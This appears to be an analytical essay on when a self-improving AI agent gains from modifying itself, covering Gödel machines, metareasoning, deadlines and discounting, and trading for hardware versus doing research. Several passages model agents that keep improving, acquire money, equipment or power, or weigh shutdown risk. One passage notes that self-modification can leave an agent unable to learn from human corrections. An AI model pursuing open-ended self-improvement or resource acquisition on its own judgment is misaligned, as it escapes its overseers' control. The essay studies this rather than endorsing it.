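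### Predicting a better reasoner

The test in this example is unusually informative because it shows exactly how well the successor will do. In practice, the agent has to judge a system that may find actions it would never have thought of. It can't work out what the successor would do in every situation, because an agent that could do that without much computation would have little need for a successor.

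An agent may not need to predict its successor's reasoning in detail to estimate the benefit of building it. If the successor is a faster copy that reaches the same conclusions, the agent can estimate the benefit from the speedup and how much it loses by waiting. If the successor reasons in a new way, the agent can still estimate how often it will succeed without knowing how, just as a weak chess player can safely predict that a champion will win without foreseeing the moves.

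According to Liu, an agent can estimate the effect of a computation from statistics on earlier ones. A chess program can collect data from millions of searches, but a self-improving agent may have made only a few modifications, and each one changed the agent that the earlier data described.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) includes this difficulty among the problems of AI systems embedded in the real world, which have to evaluate increases to their own limited computing resources. The standard equations for an ideal agent define the value of an action as its immediate utility plus the probability-weighted value of the best action in each situation that might follow. They are little help here because they assume the agent will find that best action, however much calculation it takes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) points out that one such ideal agent, AIXI, generally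 needs unlimited computing for every new input.

The equations assume an agent that already chooses perfectly, so they give extra intelligence no value as an aid to choosing. A real agent often misses the best action, and a step benefits it by making it miss less often. The agent can't calculate that benefit by working through all the choices it would make with a bigger computer, because it would need the bigger computer to do so.

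Hibbard proposes a self-modelling agent, which learns a model of itself and its environment and uses it to evaluate increases in its resources. Such an agent could, for example, record how well its decisions turned out with more or less computing power, and then extrapolate. Extrapolation is most reliable close to what the agent has already tried, which is an advantage of small steps. A modification unlike any earlier one would still be hard to value, even if its potential benefit was large.

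### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, an agent designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, instead changes its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Its initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher that looks for useful changes to any of the software, including the searcher itself.

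The searcher starts from axioms, statements it may use without proving them. They describe how the hardware works, what each instruction costs, what the designers know about the environment, and the initial program itself. They also include the rules of probability and the utility function, which in the typical case is the expected total of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life:

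*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each time step and *T* is the last step. The hardware axioms describe limits such as memory size. Every operation takes time, so an hour of proof search leaves one hour less for earning rewards. The machine can therefore compare the reward it loses by searching for an improvement with the reward it gains from that improvement.

To find proofs, the searcher runs many short programs called proof techniques. It gives each one running time in proportion to a probability set in advance, then doubles the total time in each round and admits less probable techniques. The instructions for writing proofs prevent a technique from inserting a theorem that does not follow from the axioms or from the machine's observations of its own state. A technique can also write a program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out a particular change. The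 machine runs *switchprog* once it has proved a statement of this form:

*u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at *t*₁, and keep searching)

Checking a proof takes time, so *t*₁ must be slightly in the future. If too little time remains before *t*₁ when the machine checks, it does not make the change.

The second half of the inequality, the expected utility of not switching, includes whatever the machine would gain by continuing to search, since it may find a better change. To accept a change, the machine must therefore prove that making it now is worth more than waiting for another.

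Suppose a machine has 100 days left and produces one unit a day, except while it is searching for changes or making them. It has found a five-day change that would raise output by 10%. Two more days of search would certainly reveal another five-day change, which would replace the first and raise output to 20% above the original level. If the machine makes the first change now, it can produce 104.5 units, or 105.6 if it later replaces that change with the second. If it waits for the second change, it can produce 111.6. The inequality is therefore false for the first change, and a machine with correct axioms could not prove it, even though making that change is better than never changing at all.

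Schmidhuber calls the accepted changes globally optimal, meaning optimal relative to the utility function, axioms and proof searcher that the machine started with. A much better program may still exist that the machine has no prospect of finding. The proof must also account for what the new software will do later, including any further changes it makes to itself.

A Gödel machine could decide to keep improving itself or to stop, depending on its environment. Schmidhuber imagines one with a life of 100 years that spends ten of them building faster hardware, because it has proved that this will increase its total reward. If it earned nothing during those ten years, the new hardware would have to raise its yearly reward by more than 11% for its total to increase. If the greatest reward came from pressing a lever as fast as possible, the machine might instead delete most of its software, including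 the proof searcher. A Gödel machine might also change how it divides its time between searching for proofs and other work.

The designers, not the machine, make the initial decision to look for improvements when they install a proof searcher and give it a share of the computing time. The machine can reduce that share only after proving that it should, so it might search for a long time even in an environment where self-improvement was never worthwhile.

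#### Why useful proofs are rare

Schmidhuber points out that to justify a change, a proof needs to show only which option is better, not how much each is worth. If a rewrite takes almost no time and makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, a machine with a long life ahead may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating its total future reward. Limited changes are often easier to justify than complete rewrites. For example, if the fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30, an agent may be able to prove that it should leave for the supermarket now and work out the details of the route later.

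Other changes may be useful but impossible to prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine must ignore any change whose value depends on one of them. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that results about infinite classes of programs matter little to a machine that faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. His reply seems reasonable, but two practical obstacles remain.

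An agent may need a long time to find a proof. Under the paper's example distribution, a proof technique with 20 instructions from a language of 50 has a probability of about one in 10³⁴. The search could then take roughly 10³⁴ times as many operations as the technique itself. At a billion billion operations a second, it could last more than 300 million years for each operation the technique needs. Designers could shorten the search by supplying useful theorems in advance, and the paper ends with the question of which ones to choose.

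The other obstacle is that the machine needs precise assumptions about its environment. Suppose a new planning method does better on 1,000 test problems. The machine can use those results in a proof only if its axioms relate future problems to past ones. It can prove statements about expected reward, so it doesn't need certainty, but someone has to provide a suitable theory of the environment. Nobody has such a theory for environments that involve people or markets in a form that a proof searcher could use.

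Schmidhuber answers the objection that a Gödel machine's proofs are hard to find by saying that people face the same fundamental limits. This is true when people try to prove something, but engineers also adopt improvements that have worked well in tests, as do later self-improving systems. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

### Estimating the value of estimating

The one-day test described earlier is worth 1.2 units, but calculating that figure also takes time. The agent could ask whether the calculation is worthwhile, and then whether that question is worth asking. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best way to think about a decision is often harder than the decision itself. This reasoning about reasoning is usually called *metareasoning*. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies use greedy or approximate solutions or cover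 only small problems.

An agent can limit the effort it puts into evaluating a step without solving the whole problem. If it could learn instantly and without effort whether the five-day step would work, it would expect 102.25 units, the average of 104.5 if the step works and 100 if it doesn't. That is 2.25 units more than it would get from direct work. Thinking about the step can't be worth more than this perfect foresight, so the agent should not plan to use more than 2.25 units' worth of effort on it, including any thinking about how to think.

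Hay and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. An agent that chooses its computations optimally performs, on average, no more of them than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In a particular case it may perform many more, and their total cost can exceed what the decision is worth. This can happen when favourable and unfavourable results keep cancelling out. The agent is then as uncertain as when it started, and because it can't recover the time already used, one more computation may again be worthwhile.

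Horvitz and Breese end the regress by having the agent use a formula that takes a small, fixed amount of time, without first calculating whether to use it. In their example, the agent spends 0.01 seconds working out how long to think and includes that time in the total. This works well when the formula fits the problem, but the agent needs some other way to detect when the formula doesn't fit.

Russell and Subramanian prefer choosing a good program in advance to optimising every deliberation. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Such a program can use crude rules about when to think without justifying each use, provided the rules work well overall. A self-improving agent is partly its own designer, so it would have to search for a good program itself, but it could spread that effort over all the decisions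 the program later made.

The Gödel machine doesn't need a separate calculation for each level of reasoning, because its utility function accounts for the resources used by proof search. One proof that a change is worthwhile covers the change's effects on all later reasoning, including reasoning about reasoning. But the machine hasn't proved that its initial proof searcher is worth the resources it uses, so at first it also relies on a choice its designers made.

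### Language models and the value of thinking

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and each additional word uses computing power. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that longer reasoning is often uncorrelated with correctness and can reduce accuracy. They argue that the models have an implicit ability to stop at the right point, but the usual ways of generating text obscure it.

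An agent that divides a budget between several tasks must also judge their value. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly decides which work is worth doing. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, it outperformed direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may have come from extra computing rather than better choices.

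Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, studied a decision closer to self-improvement. They compare their work with *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), which found that reasoning models respond only weakly to the points at stake when they divide a shared budget between questions. That computation improves the output of a fixed model, whereas the learner in Li and colleagues' study can spend resources once to consider a richer set of hypotheses and benefit for the rest of the task.

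The learner predicts labels for 16 ordered positions. Under the simple rules, the label is 0 below a threshold position and 1 from that position up. A few unexpected labels might be noise or isolated exceptions, or they might mean that the threshold has moved. They could also come from a richer rule, under which the labels return to 0 above a second position. The learner can wait for more evidence, correct its prediction for a single position, or use more resources to include the richer rules.

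Let *H* be the number of rounds left, *p* the probability that the task needs the richer rules and *c* the price of adding them. The rules bring a gain of Δ per round if the learner needs them and a loss of δ per round if it doesn't. Adding them now, compared with never adding them, is worth

*H*[*p*Δ − (1 − *p*)δ] − *c*.

With *p* = 0.6, Δ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and *c* = 4, for example, the learner should add the rules if it has 30 rounds left but not if it has 20, even though it will probably need them in both cases. Li and colleagues found the same gap in their exact solution, where the richer explanation becomes more probable long before it is worth adopting, except when adopting it takes the fewest resources.

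The researchers then tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Given only the history of labels, the prices and the number of rounds left, the models made almost the same decision regardless of the evidence. At the points where adding the richer rules was optimal, the models' predictions had moved towards those rules in 53% to 65% of cases, yet ten of the thirteen models never added them. When the researchers stated the expected gain per round, eleven models responded to it but barely responded to the price or the number of rounds left.

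Three models that could reason before answering did much better. They weighed the stated gain against the price and the rounds left in roughly the right proportions. But when they had to work from the history alone, only Qwen 3 8B finished reasoning within its limit, and it still did not estimate the gain.

Much smaller networks trained specifically for this task came close to the best possible decisions. Some learned only from the utility they obtained, without seeing any correct decisions. An agent with enough practice on similar cases could therefore learn to judge an improvement without an elaborate calculation each time.

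The language models in the experiment were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their failure is weak evidence about what those systems can do. But the task was easier in one respect than judging a real self-modification, because Li and colleagues told the models the price and the number of rounds left. A self-improving agent would have to estimate both.

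## Judging one step or planning the whole sequence

Under the one-step rule, an agent considers only whether the next improvement is worth taking. It could instead plan a whole series of improvements before starting the first. Both methods lead to the same choice in the basic example, where every step offers the same gain for the same effort. They can lead to different choices when an early step is useful only because of a later one, or when it makes later steps harder.

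### A long climb without a plan

In the basic example, each step stops production for five days and raises daily output by 10%. An agent with 100 days left that takes *n* steps before starting work has 100 − 5*n* days for production, so its total output is

(100 − 5*n*) × 1.1^*n*.

| Steps taken | Days left | Daily output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 1.10 | 104.5 |
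| 3 | 85 | 1.33 | 113.1 |
| 6 | 70 | 1.77 | 124.0 |
| 9 | 55 | 2.36 | 129.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.59 | 129.7 |
| 12 | 40 | 3.14 | 125.5 |
| 15 | 25 | 4.18 | 104.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 6.73 | 0 |

The total is highest at nine or ten steps. An agent following the one-step rule reaches this point without planning ahead, because another 10% gain is worth taking as long as more than 55 days remain. After nine steps, exactly 55 days remain and the agent produces more than twice as much each day as at the start. A tenth step would leave the total unchanged, and an eleventh would lower it.

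The rule works here because the steps stay the same while the time left shrinks. With *R* days left, a step that takes *c* days and raises daily output by a fraction *g* multiplies total output over those *R* days by (*R* − *c*)(1 + *g*)/*R*. This factor falls as *R* does, so once it drops below one it stays there, and no later step can make up for one that lowers total output.

The agent stops 55 days before its deadline, however distant the deadline is. With 1,000 days left, it would take 189 steps and become about 67 million times as productive. No real agent could keep finding equal improvements that each took the same amount of time for that long. If each step took twice as long as the one before, the agent would stop after five steps. The number of steps depends on how much time the agent has and how quickly the steps lengthen. Looking only one step ahead doesn't reduce that number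 in either case.

An agent that improves itself before starting work does delay all its results. If it takes nine steps, it produces nothing for 45 days. If someone shut it down on day 50, it would have made 11.8 units, when it could have made 50 by working from the start.

### Growing first and producing later

If improvement is continuous, a formula gives the best time to stop. Let *T* be the horizon, *s* the time spent on improvement and *g* now the rate at which ability grows during that time. The agent then produces for *T* − *s* days at a rate of e^(*gs*), and its total output is

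(*T* − *s*) × e^(*gs*).

One more day of improvement costs a day of production and raises output by a fraction *g* on each of the *T* − *s* days that remain. The extra day is worthwhile as long as *g*(*T* − *s*) is greater than one, so the agent should stop at

*s* = *T* − 1/*g*.

If the horizon is shorter than 1/*g*, the agent should not start improving. For a gain of 10% every five days, *g* is about 0.019 a day and 1/*g* is about 52.5 days. The agent should therefore improve for 47.5 days and then work, for a total of 129.8 units. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, which makes 1/*g* about 8.7 months. An agent whose output rose in line with that efficiency should keep improving until about 8.7 months before its deadline.

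An agent that split its effort evenly between improvement and production for all 100 days would produce only 83.6 units, fewer than if it had never improved. It would do much of its production while its ability was still low, and some of its improvement too late to use. Improvement is most valuable early, when the agent has the most time to benefit from it, and production is best left until its ability is highest.

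In optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions over time, a solution that switches completely from one activity to another is called *bang-bang*. An annual plant has a similar choice between growing leaves, which capture energy for further growth, and making seeds before winter. If its growth is proportional to its leaves and winter comes on a fixed date, it produces the most seeds by growing only leaves at first and then making only seeds.

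The switch is sharp only if progress is proportional to effort. If a second researcher adds less than the first, the agent should do some of both at the same time.

### Steps that pay only together

Suppose three five-day steps double an agent's output, but only when all three are complete. For example, the agent might have to rewrite its memory, its planning software and the connection between them before any of the new code is useful. With 100 days left, the first step alone lowers total output from 100 units to 95, so an agent using the one-step rule would reject it. Completing all three steps leaves 85 days at two units a day, or 170 units.

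The agent can correct this mistake by treating the three improvements as a single 15-day step with a gain of 100%, which is worth taking whenever more than 30 days remain. The agent can partly choose what counts as one step, and if it considered improvements in groups of three, it would not need to plan further ahead than one group.

Such a project can still be worthwhile when success is uncertain. Suppose each of the three steps has an even chance of working, and one failure makes the whole project useless. The chance of complete success is then one in eight, so an agent that learned the outcome only at the end would expect 95.6 units and should refuse the project. If it found out after each step, it could give up at the first failure and return to work with 95, 90 or 85 days left. Its expected total would then be 101.9 units, slightly more than the 100 from direct work. Small steps help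 here because they let the agent abandon a bad project early, but it benefits only if it is willing to begin a project whose first step alone doesn't make up for the time it takes.

Some steps add nothing to output but make later steps faster. Suppose the agent could spend five days building a testing tool that halved the time every later step took. An agent following the one-step rule would reject the tool, because building it lowers output from 100 units to 95. But with the tool, each later step would take 2.5 days and be worthwhile as long as more than 27.5 days remained. The agent could take 27 steps and produce about 361 units, nearly three times what it could achieve without the tool.

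The tool can be worthwhile even for an agent that should refuse every ordinary step. With 50 days left, a five-day step that adds 10% would reduce total output. If the agent builds the tool instead, it has 45 days left, takes seven of the faster steps and produces 53.6 units, compared with 50 from working directly. With 40 days left, it would produce less by building the tool than by working directly. Research tools, better experiments and faster training all have this indirect value, so an agent that judged them only by their immediate effect on output would invest too little in them.

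### Steps that make later improvement harder

The one-step rule can also accept a step it should reject. Suppose the agent can choose between an ordinary five-day step that adds 10% and a shortcut that adds 20% in the same time but leaves its code so tangled that every later step takes ten days. Under the rule, the agent takes the shortcut, because it yields 114 units rather than 104.5. It then has 95 days left, but a ten-day step that adds 10% increases the total only if more than 110 days remain. The agent therefore stops at 114 units, whereas a series of ordinary steps would have yielded 129.7.

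Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, studied a version of this problem in which an agent can damage its own ability to learn. Their agent makes any change that it can prove will immediately increase its utility. The change may affect its learning algorithm, its architecture, its hardware, the set of rules it can learn or how it approves changes.

Their result concerns a learner's *capacity*, which they measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of data points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label numbers "yes" from some threshold upward and "no" below it have a VC dimension of one. A single number can get either label, depending on the threshold, but no threshold labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no". A set with higher capacity can describe more complicated patterns, and it can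 also fit more random noise.

If a learner's set of rules has VC dimension *K*, and it picks the rule that best fits *m* examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most roughly

√((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*m*).

This guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data. When *K* is large, doubling it roughly doubles the number of examples the learner needs for the same guarantee. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps such a guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity it can reach through changes it would accept. Without a limit, no number of examples is enough for every state the agent might reach.

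The revised proofs apply the limit to all the rules the agent could reach, taken together. Limiting each set separately is not enough, because an agent could always use a set containing a single rule, which has a VC dimension of zero, and still reach every possible rule by switching between such sets.

To show that an agent might destroy its own ability to learn, Wang and colleagues assume that it values a good fit to its existing data and also receives a bonus for greater capacity. If a change that adds capacity without worsening the fit is always available, the agent will keep accepting such changes because each one raises its utility. This argument depends heavily on the bonus. Without it, an agent that already fitted its data perfectly would gain nothing from another change and would stop, although it might by then have fitted a lot of noise. They point out that the limit on capacity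 matters even without a bonus, because any policy that allows capacity to grow may exceed it.

A step that saves resources can be just as harmful. An agent might, for instance, move to hardware with a fixed amount of memory, too small to record how its examples differ. Two sets of examples that call for different thresholds can then leave it in the same internal state, so it must get one of them wrong. The agent can no longer learn even the simple threshold rules reliably, however many examples it sees.

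#### The experiments

In the first experiment, a model learned to classify data from 150 training examples and could modify itself by moving to higher-degree polynomials, up to degree 30. One version accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen its fit to the training data. The other, called Two-Gate, accepted a change only if it improved results on 60 separate validation examples by a set margin and kept capacity below a cap. Averaged over five runs, the first version misclassified 40.9% of new examples and Two-Gate 35.0%. Wang and colleagues had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so even a perfect rule would have misclassified about 35%.

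The result is weaker evidence against the one-step rule than it may seem. Two-Gate also judges each change by its immediate effect, but measures that effect on data the model was not trained on. Its advantage may have come mostly from this better measure. Two-Gate accepted only a few early changes, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the cap from that of the validation test.

The second experiment kept the set of rules fixed and varied how long the model trained. One version stopped when the combined size of its updates reached a preset limit, while the other continued for 50,000 updates. Longer training produced a larger gap between performance on the training data and on new data. A small gap doesn't by itself mean good performance, since a model that has learned nothing has hardly any gap.

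Large neural networks often do well on new data despite having far more capacity than these guarantees allow. Wang and colleagues accept that a single such model may generalise well, but argue that risk builds up over hundreds of self-modifications. Their experiments are too small to show whether this happens in large systems. They suggest capping capacity rather than stopping improvement altogether. The cap would be proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so an agent with four times as much data could have twice the capacity.

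Requiring a minimum gain from each step also limits the number of steps. If every accepted change must lower the error rate by at least τ, the number of changes can't exceed the difference between the starting and lowest achievable error rates, divided by τ. An agent that starts with a 50% error rate, can't go below 35% and requires a gain of one percentage point per change will make at most 15 changes. The basic example has no such limit on total improvement, which is why the same kind of requirement allows 189 steps there.

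Losing the ability to learn also affects the people who oversee an agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human feedback and other safety measures, which work by giving the agent signals to learn from. If the agent's own changes have left it unable to generalise from a limited number of corrections, correcting it may have little effect.

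### Deadlines and discounting

An agent that doesn't know its deadline may behave very differently from one that does. Suppose it faces a constant 1% risk of shutdown each day. It expects to run for another 100 days on average, as long as the agent in the basic example has. If it takes a five-day step, it has about a 95% chance of surviving to use it, and can then expect another 100 days at 1.1 units a day. Its expected output is 104.6 units, compared with 100 without the step, so it should take the step. It then faces the same choice with higher output, so the same reasoning supports every later step.

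| Steps before starting work | Chance of producing anything | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 9 | 64% | 150 |
| 20 | 37% | 248 |
| 50 | 8% | 964 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 9,285 |

In this case, each further step raises expected output, even as the chance of producing anything falls towards zero. No number of steps is therefore best, and an agent following the one-step rule would never stop to produce anything. A fixed deadline prevents this because the agent can see that it has less time left after each step.

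Discounting has the same effect as a constant risk of shutdown. An agent that discounts the future at 1% a day gives each day's output about 1% less weight than the previous day's, and arrives at the same comparison even if nothing threatens it. In general, with no deadline and a discount rate of ρ a day, a step is worthwhile if

ρ < ln(1 + *g*)/*c*.

For the five-day step that adds 10%, the limit on the discount rate is about 1.9% a day. An agent with a higher rate never starts improving and one with a lower rate never stops, so discounting alone does not make an agent improve for a while and then start work. That can happen if each step takes longer than the last. At a discount rate of 0.5% a day, the agent accepts a 10% improvement only if it takes less than about 19 days. If the steps take 5, 10 and 20 days, the agent completes the first two and then starts work.

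We should not expect an impatient agent to make itself more patient to justify a longer sequence of improvements. Hibbard proved that an ideal agent with unlimited resources, which modifies itself only for a strict increase in value, would never modify itself, and he concluded that it would not choose to change its discounting. The agent would judge a more patient successor by its own current discount rate, and by that standard the successor would wait too long for its rewards.

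A deadline limits self-improvement only to the extent that the agent's goal ends there. Suppose someone gives an agent ten tasks in a row, each lasting 50 days. If the agent cares only about the current task, it rejects the five-day step every time and produces 500 units in total. If it cares about all ten, it can produce 544.5 units by taking a single step at the start, and many more steps may be worthwhile after that.

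### Goals that an agent can complete

Some sceptics deny that an agent would make these comparisons at all. They object to Omohundro's drive to self-improvement because an agent can have a goal without wanting to reach it quickly or efficiently. An agent told only to get to Africa could wait for continental drift to take it there. On this view, someone has to design in both the preference for speed and any tendency to look for better methods, and a chess program that lacks both will never start rebuilding itself to play better chess.

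This is right about existing chess programs, which choose between moves and cannot rewrite themselves. It is less convincing for an agent that plans over a wide range of actions. People build such agents to get things done, and usually want them done soon. Even an agent with no explicit preference for speed has a slight reason to hurry if it might be destroyed before it reaches its goal.

However, a reason to hurry is not always a reason to self-improve. If an agent can sail to Africa in 30 days, it shouldn't spend 20 days designing a ship that makes the trip in 15, because it would arrive five days later. An agent that risks being destroyed has reason to prefer whichever plan finishes first, which is often the one that starts immediately.

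The sceptic has a better argument when the agent's goal can be completed. An agent that only has to fetch a cup of coffee needs to be about as intelligent as a competent waiter. Once it has delivered the coffee, more intelligence seems to have no use.

The usual reply is that the agent can never be certain of success. It might drop the cup, or have a fault it hasn't noticed. Suppose it has a 99% chance of delivering the coffee and each step would remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first step raises its chance to 99.9%, the second to 99.99% and the third to 99.999%. An agent that cares only about success has a reason to take every step if the steps have no downside.

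Suppose each step also delays the coffee, which lowers the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points because the customer may leave. The agent should then take only two steps, because the first gains 0.9 points and the second 0.09, but the third gains only 0.009. All the later steps together can add no more than the remaining risk of failure. A goal that the agent can complete therefore limits the total benefit of self-improvement, and even a small loss from each step is enough to make further steps not worth taking.

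The opportunity cost may fall to nearly zero, though, for an agent whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee, because it has nothing else to do with its time afterwards. If it still cares whether the delivery succeeded, it could keep improving its sensors and reasoning to check, for an extremely small but positive gain. The sceptical proposal works only if the agent has a better use for its resources, and an agent with a very modest goal may not have one.

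Designers could give an AI a reason to stop improving itself by penalizing effort. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a goal such as using as few resources as possible would limit an AI's growth. Designers could also build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. If it already has a 99% chance of success and that meets its standard, it doesn't need to improve itself at all. But its standard doesn't rule out self-improvement, so it might choose a plan with many rounds of it if that was the first acceptable plan it found.

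Many useful goals have no natural end. Fetching a coffee takes minutes, but keeping the office supplied with coffee may take years, and making as much money as possible is never finished. An agent with such an open-ended goal has a long horizon, so small improvements have time to produce benefits that outweigh the resources spent on them. Designers can avoid this by assigning only short tasks, but some may want the larger results that an open-ended goal could bring.

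### Gaps in the climb

An agent that considers only small steps may improve for some time and then get stuck. Suppose the agent in the basic example can take three ordinary steps, and then the only improvement left is the one that doubles output after three more steps. Under the one-step rule, the agent stops after the ordinary steps and produces 113.1 units. If it looked three steps ahead, it would continue and produce 186.3.

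How much such gaps matter depends on how common they are and how much time the agent has. Suppose one step in 20, at random, is worth taking only together with later ones. An agent with 100 days left has about a 63% chance of completing its nine steps without meeting a gap, so the one-step rule usually makes no difference. An agent with 1,000 days left would almost certainly meet a gap before its 189th step. On average, it would take 19 steps before meeting one, making it about six times as productive.

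An agent that follows the one-step rule can therefore still improve itself many times, if each step is worth taking on its own. The rule mostly holds back agents with long horizons, because they have time to reach a gap. These agents also have the most to gain from planning past it, and in this example a three-step plan is enough to cross it. A sceptic who argues that gaps will stop self-improvement has to explain why an agent that had already made itself six times as productive could not plan three steps ahead.

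## Gaining resources or power instead of intelligence

Earning money and gaining power compete with self-improvement for an agent's time, as getting better sensors does. Suppose the agent in the basic example has 100 days left and can spend five of them earning money for equipment that raises its output by 20%. It would then produce 1.2 units a day for 95 days, or 114 units. Spending those five days on the usual self-improvement step would yield only 104.5 units, so the agent should earn the money first.

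The agent may still improve itself later, because it has 95 days left and the threshold for a step is 55 days. If the gains multiply, doing both yields 118.8 units. But if the agent could repeat the purchase on the same terms, it would never take the step, because another five days of earning would always add more than the step would. It would keep buying equipment until about 30 days were left and produce 385 units without becoming more intelligent.

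Successive purchases seldom add the same percentage to output. Suppose each one adds equipment that produces 0.2 units a day at the agent's original level of intelligence. The first purchase adds 20% to output, the second 16.7% and the sixth only 10%, the same as a step. The agent should then make five purchases followed by four steps, for a total of 161 units. It spends the first 25 days earning before it begins to improve itself.

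### Earning a salary and buying hardware

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) that an AI as capable as one person would do better to trade than to research how to improve itself. His calculation comes from a paper he gave at a 2008 conference on general AI.

Hall estimated that about 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers and that about 1% of those, roughly 30,000 people, worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they were improving AI as fast as Moore's law improved hardware. One person's share of that rate was 0.00002 a year.

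Multiplying back gives 0.6 a year for the whole field, which compounds to growth of about 82% a year. An AI equal to one researcher, working on itself full time, would improve by 0.002% in its first year and need nearly 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall doubted that it could work on itself full time, because it would have to pay for power, space and equipment like any other business. If it could reinvest 10% of its resources, as he assumed, doubling would take nearly 350,000 years.

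The same AI could hire itself out as an accountant and buy new hardware each year with its salary. It would then benefit from everyone else's work on computers, and its ability would grow slightly faster than Moore's law. An AI that was good at designing hardware should likewise sell its designs and buy its software.

On these figures, the AI should give up trade only when it could match Moore's law by its own research. Matching it would take the ability of 30,000 people if the AI did nothing else, or 300,000 if it could spare only a tenth of its resources for research. An AI that grew by trade at 0.6 a year would reach the equivalent of 30,000 people in about 17 years and 300,000 in about 21.

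Hall concluded that a self-improving AI would always do better by trading than by working alone, because the rest of the market improves too. Once human-level AI costs less than a human worker, the number of artificial minds working on cognitive science and computer hardware also grows at the pace of Moore's law. An AI that buys its chips from Intel may become better at building chips, but so does Intel, and Hall expected a solitary self-improver to fall steadily behind the market. He added that this would hold even if the AI reinvested everything and Moore's law needed only 1% as many researchers. Each of those 300 people would contribute 0.002 a year, which is still far below 0.6.

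An AI working alone would improve itself by only about 2% a year, even if it were 1,000 times as productive as a human researcher. One reader objected that an AI would have huge advantages over people in arithmetic and memory, but those advantages alone would not make its self-improvement fast.

Copying is a bigger problem for Hall's argument. Hall imagined 30,000 researchers who build an AI that can do their job, resign, and spend their salaries on servers to run 30,000 copies of it. The copies match the whole field from the first day. With hardware and software both improving at the rate of Moore's law, they grow to the equivalent of about five billion people in ten years. Hall offered this as an upper bound and did not expect an entire field to resign. But an owner with enough computers could run the copies without anyone resigning. The break-even point depends on how much computing power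 the AI starts with, so Hall's argument applies much better to one AI with a modest salary than to one owned by a large company.

Hall also denied that an AI would have a special talent for improving its own code. He argued that advances in programming soon reach everyone as tools, and that no tool had made programmers drastically more productive by 2009. His evidence is now out of date, since Anthropic's engineers report a fourfold gain from AI. His point about shared tools still has some force, because a tool that everyone can buy gives no single AI a lead.

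The salary is less secure than Hall's comparison implies. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes an economy in which machines at first raise human wages by complementing labour, but eventually take over most jobs, so that wages can fall. An AI accountant would face the same competition from other AIs. Hall accepted that the cost of labour would fall in line with Moore's law. But if wages and computer prices both halve, a year's salary buys as much hardware as before, and the accountant no longer gains from cheaper chips. Working would probably still do more for it than improving itself by 0.002% a year, but a job alone would not let it keep pace with Moore's law.

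An AI may also need other minds for their ideas. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) argued that a single mind can become so set in its ways that it stops learning, while a scientific community includes people with different biases, some of whom turn out to be right. He therefore expected unlimited self-improvement to require a community of AIs as capable as research scientists, and any takeoff to be slower than many had imagined. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which has been a poor guide to where AI first became useful.

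### Improvements that an AI cannot buy

Hall's argument assumes that the AI can buy whatever it needs. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers an AI that can buy hardware but has to write its own software, because rival projects keep their algorithms secret.

In the model, the AI's intelligence *I* depends on its software *S* and hardware *H* through the product *S*^α*H*^β. The exponents measure how much a 1% improvement in each contributes. The AI devotes a share *A* of its effort to software and the rest to earning money for hardware, so software grows at a rate of *bIA* and hardware at *cI*(1 − *A*), where *b* and *c* are constants. Intelligence grows fastest when

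*A* = α/(α + β).

If a 1% gain in software helps as much as a 1% gain in hardware, the AI spends half its effort on each. If the hardware gain helps three times as much, the AI spends a quarter of its effort on software.

In this model, the split does not depend on wages or the price of hardware. When hardware becomes cheaper, an hour's earnings buy more of it, but the AI also owns more, so each extra unit is a smaller percentage of the total. These two effects cancel exactly.

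The rule seems to contradict Hall, whose AI should spend almost nothing on research. The difference comes partly from the starting point. Hoffman assumes that the AI has already built up software and hardware in the best proportion, whereas Hall's AI starts with software that thousands of people wrote. At 0.00002 a year, it would need about 500 years to improve that software by 1%, and it could surely buy 1% more hardware much sooner. If hardware and software matter equally, Hoffman's equations imply that such an AI should buy only hardware until another 1% of hardware takes as much effort as another 1% of software, and then divide its effort between them.

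An AI with outside money can spend more of its own time on software, because a loan can pay for hardware but not for secret algorithms. If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should work only on software once the loan is worth as much as its own work. A project with wealthy investors could therefore have its AI work only on self-improvement, even though the project still spends heavily on chips.

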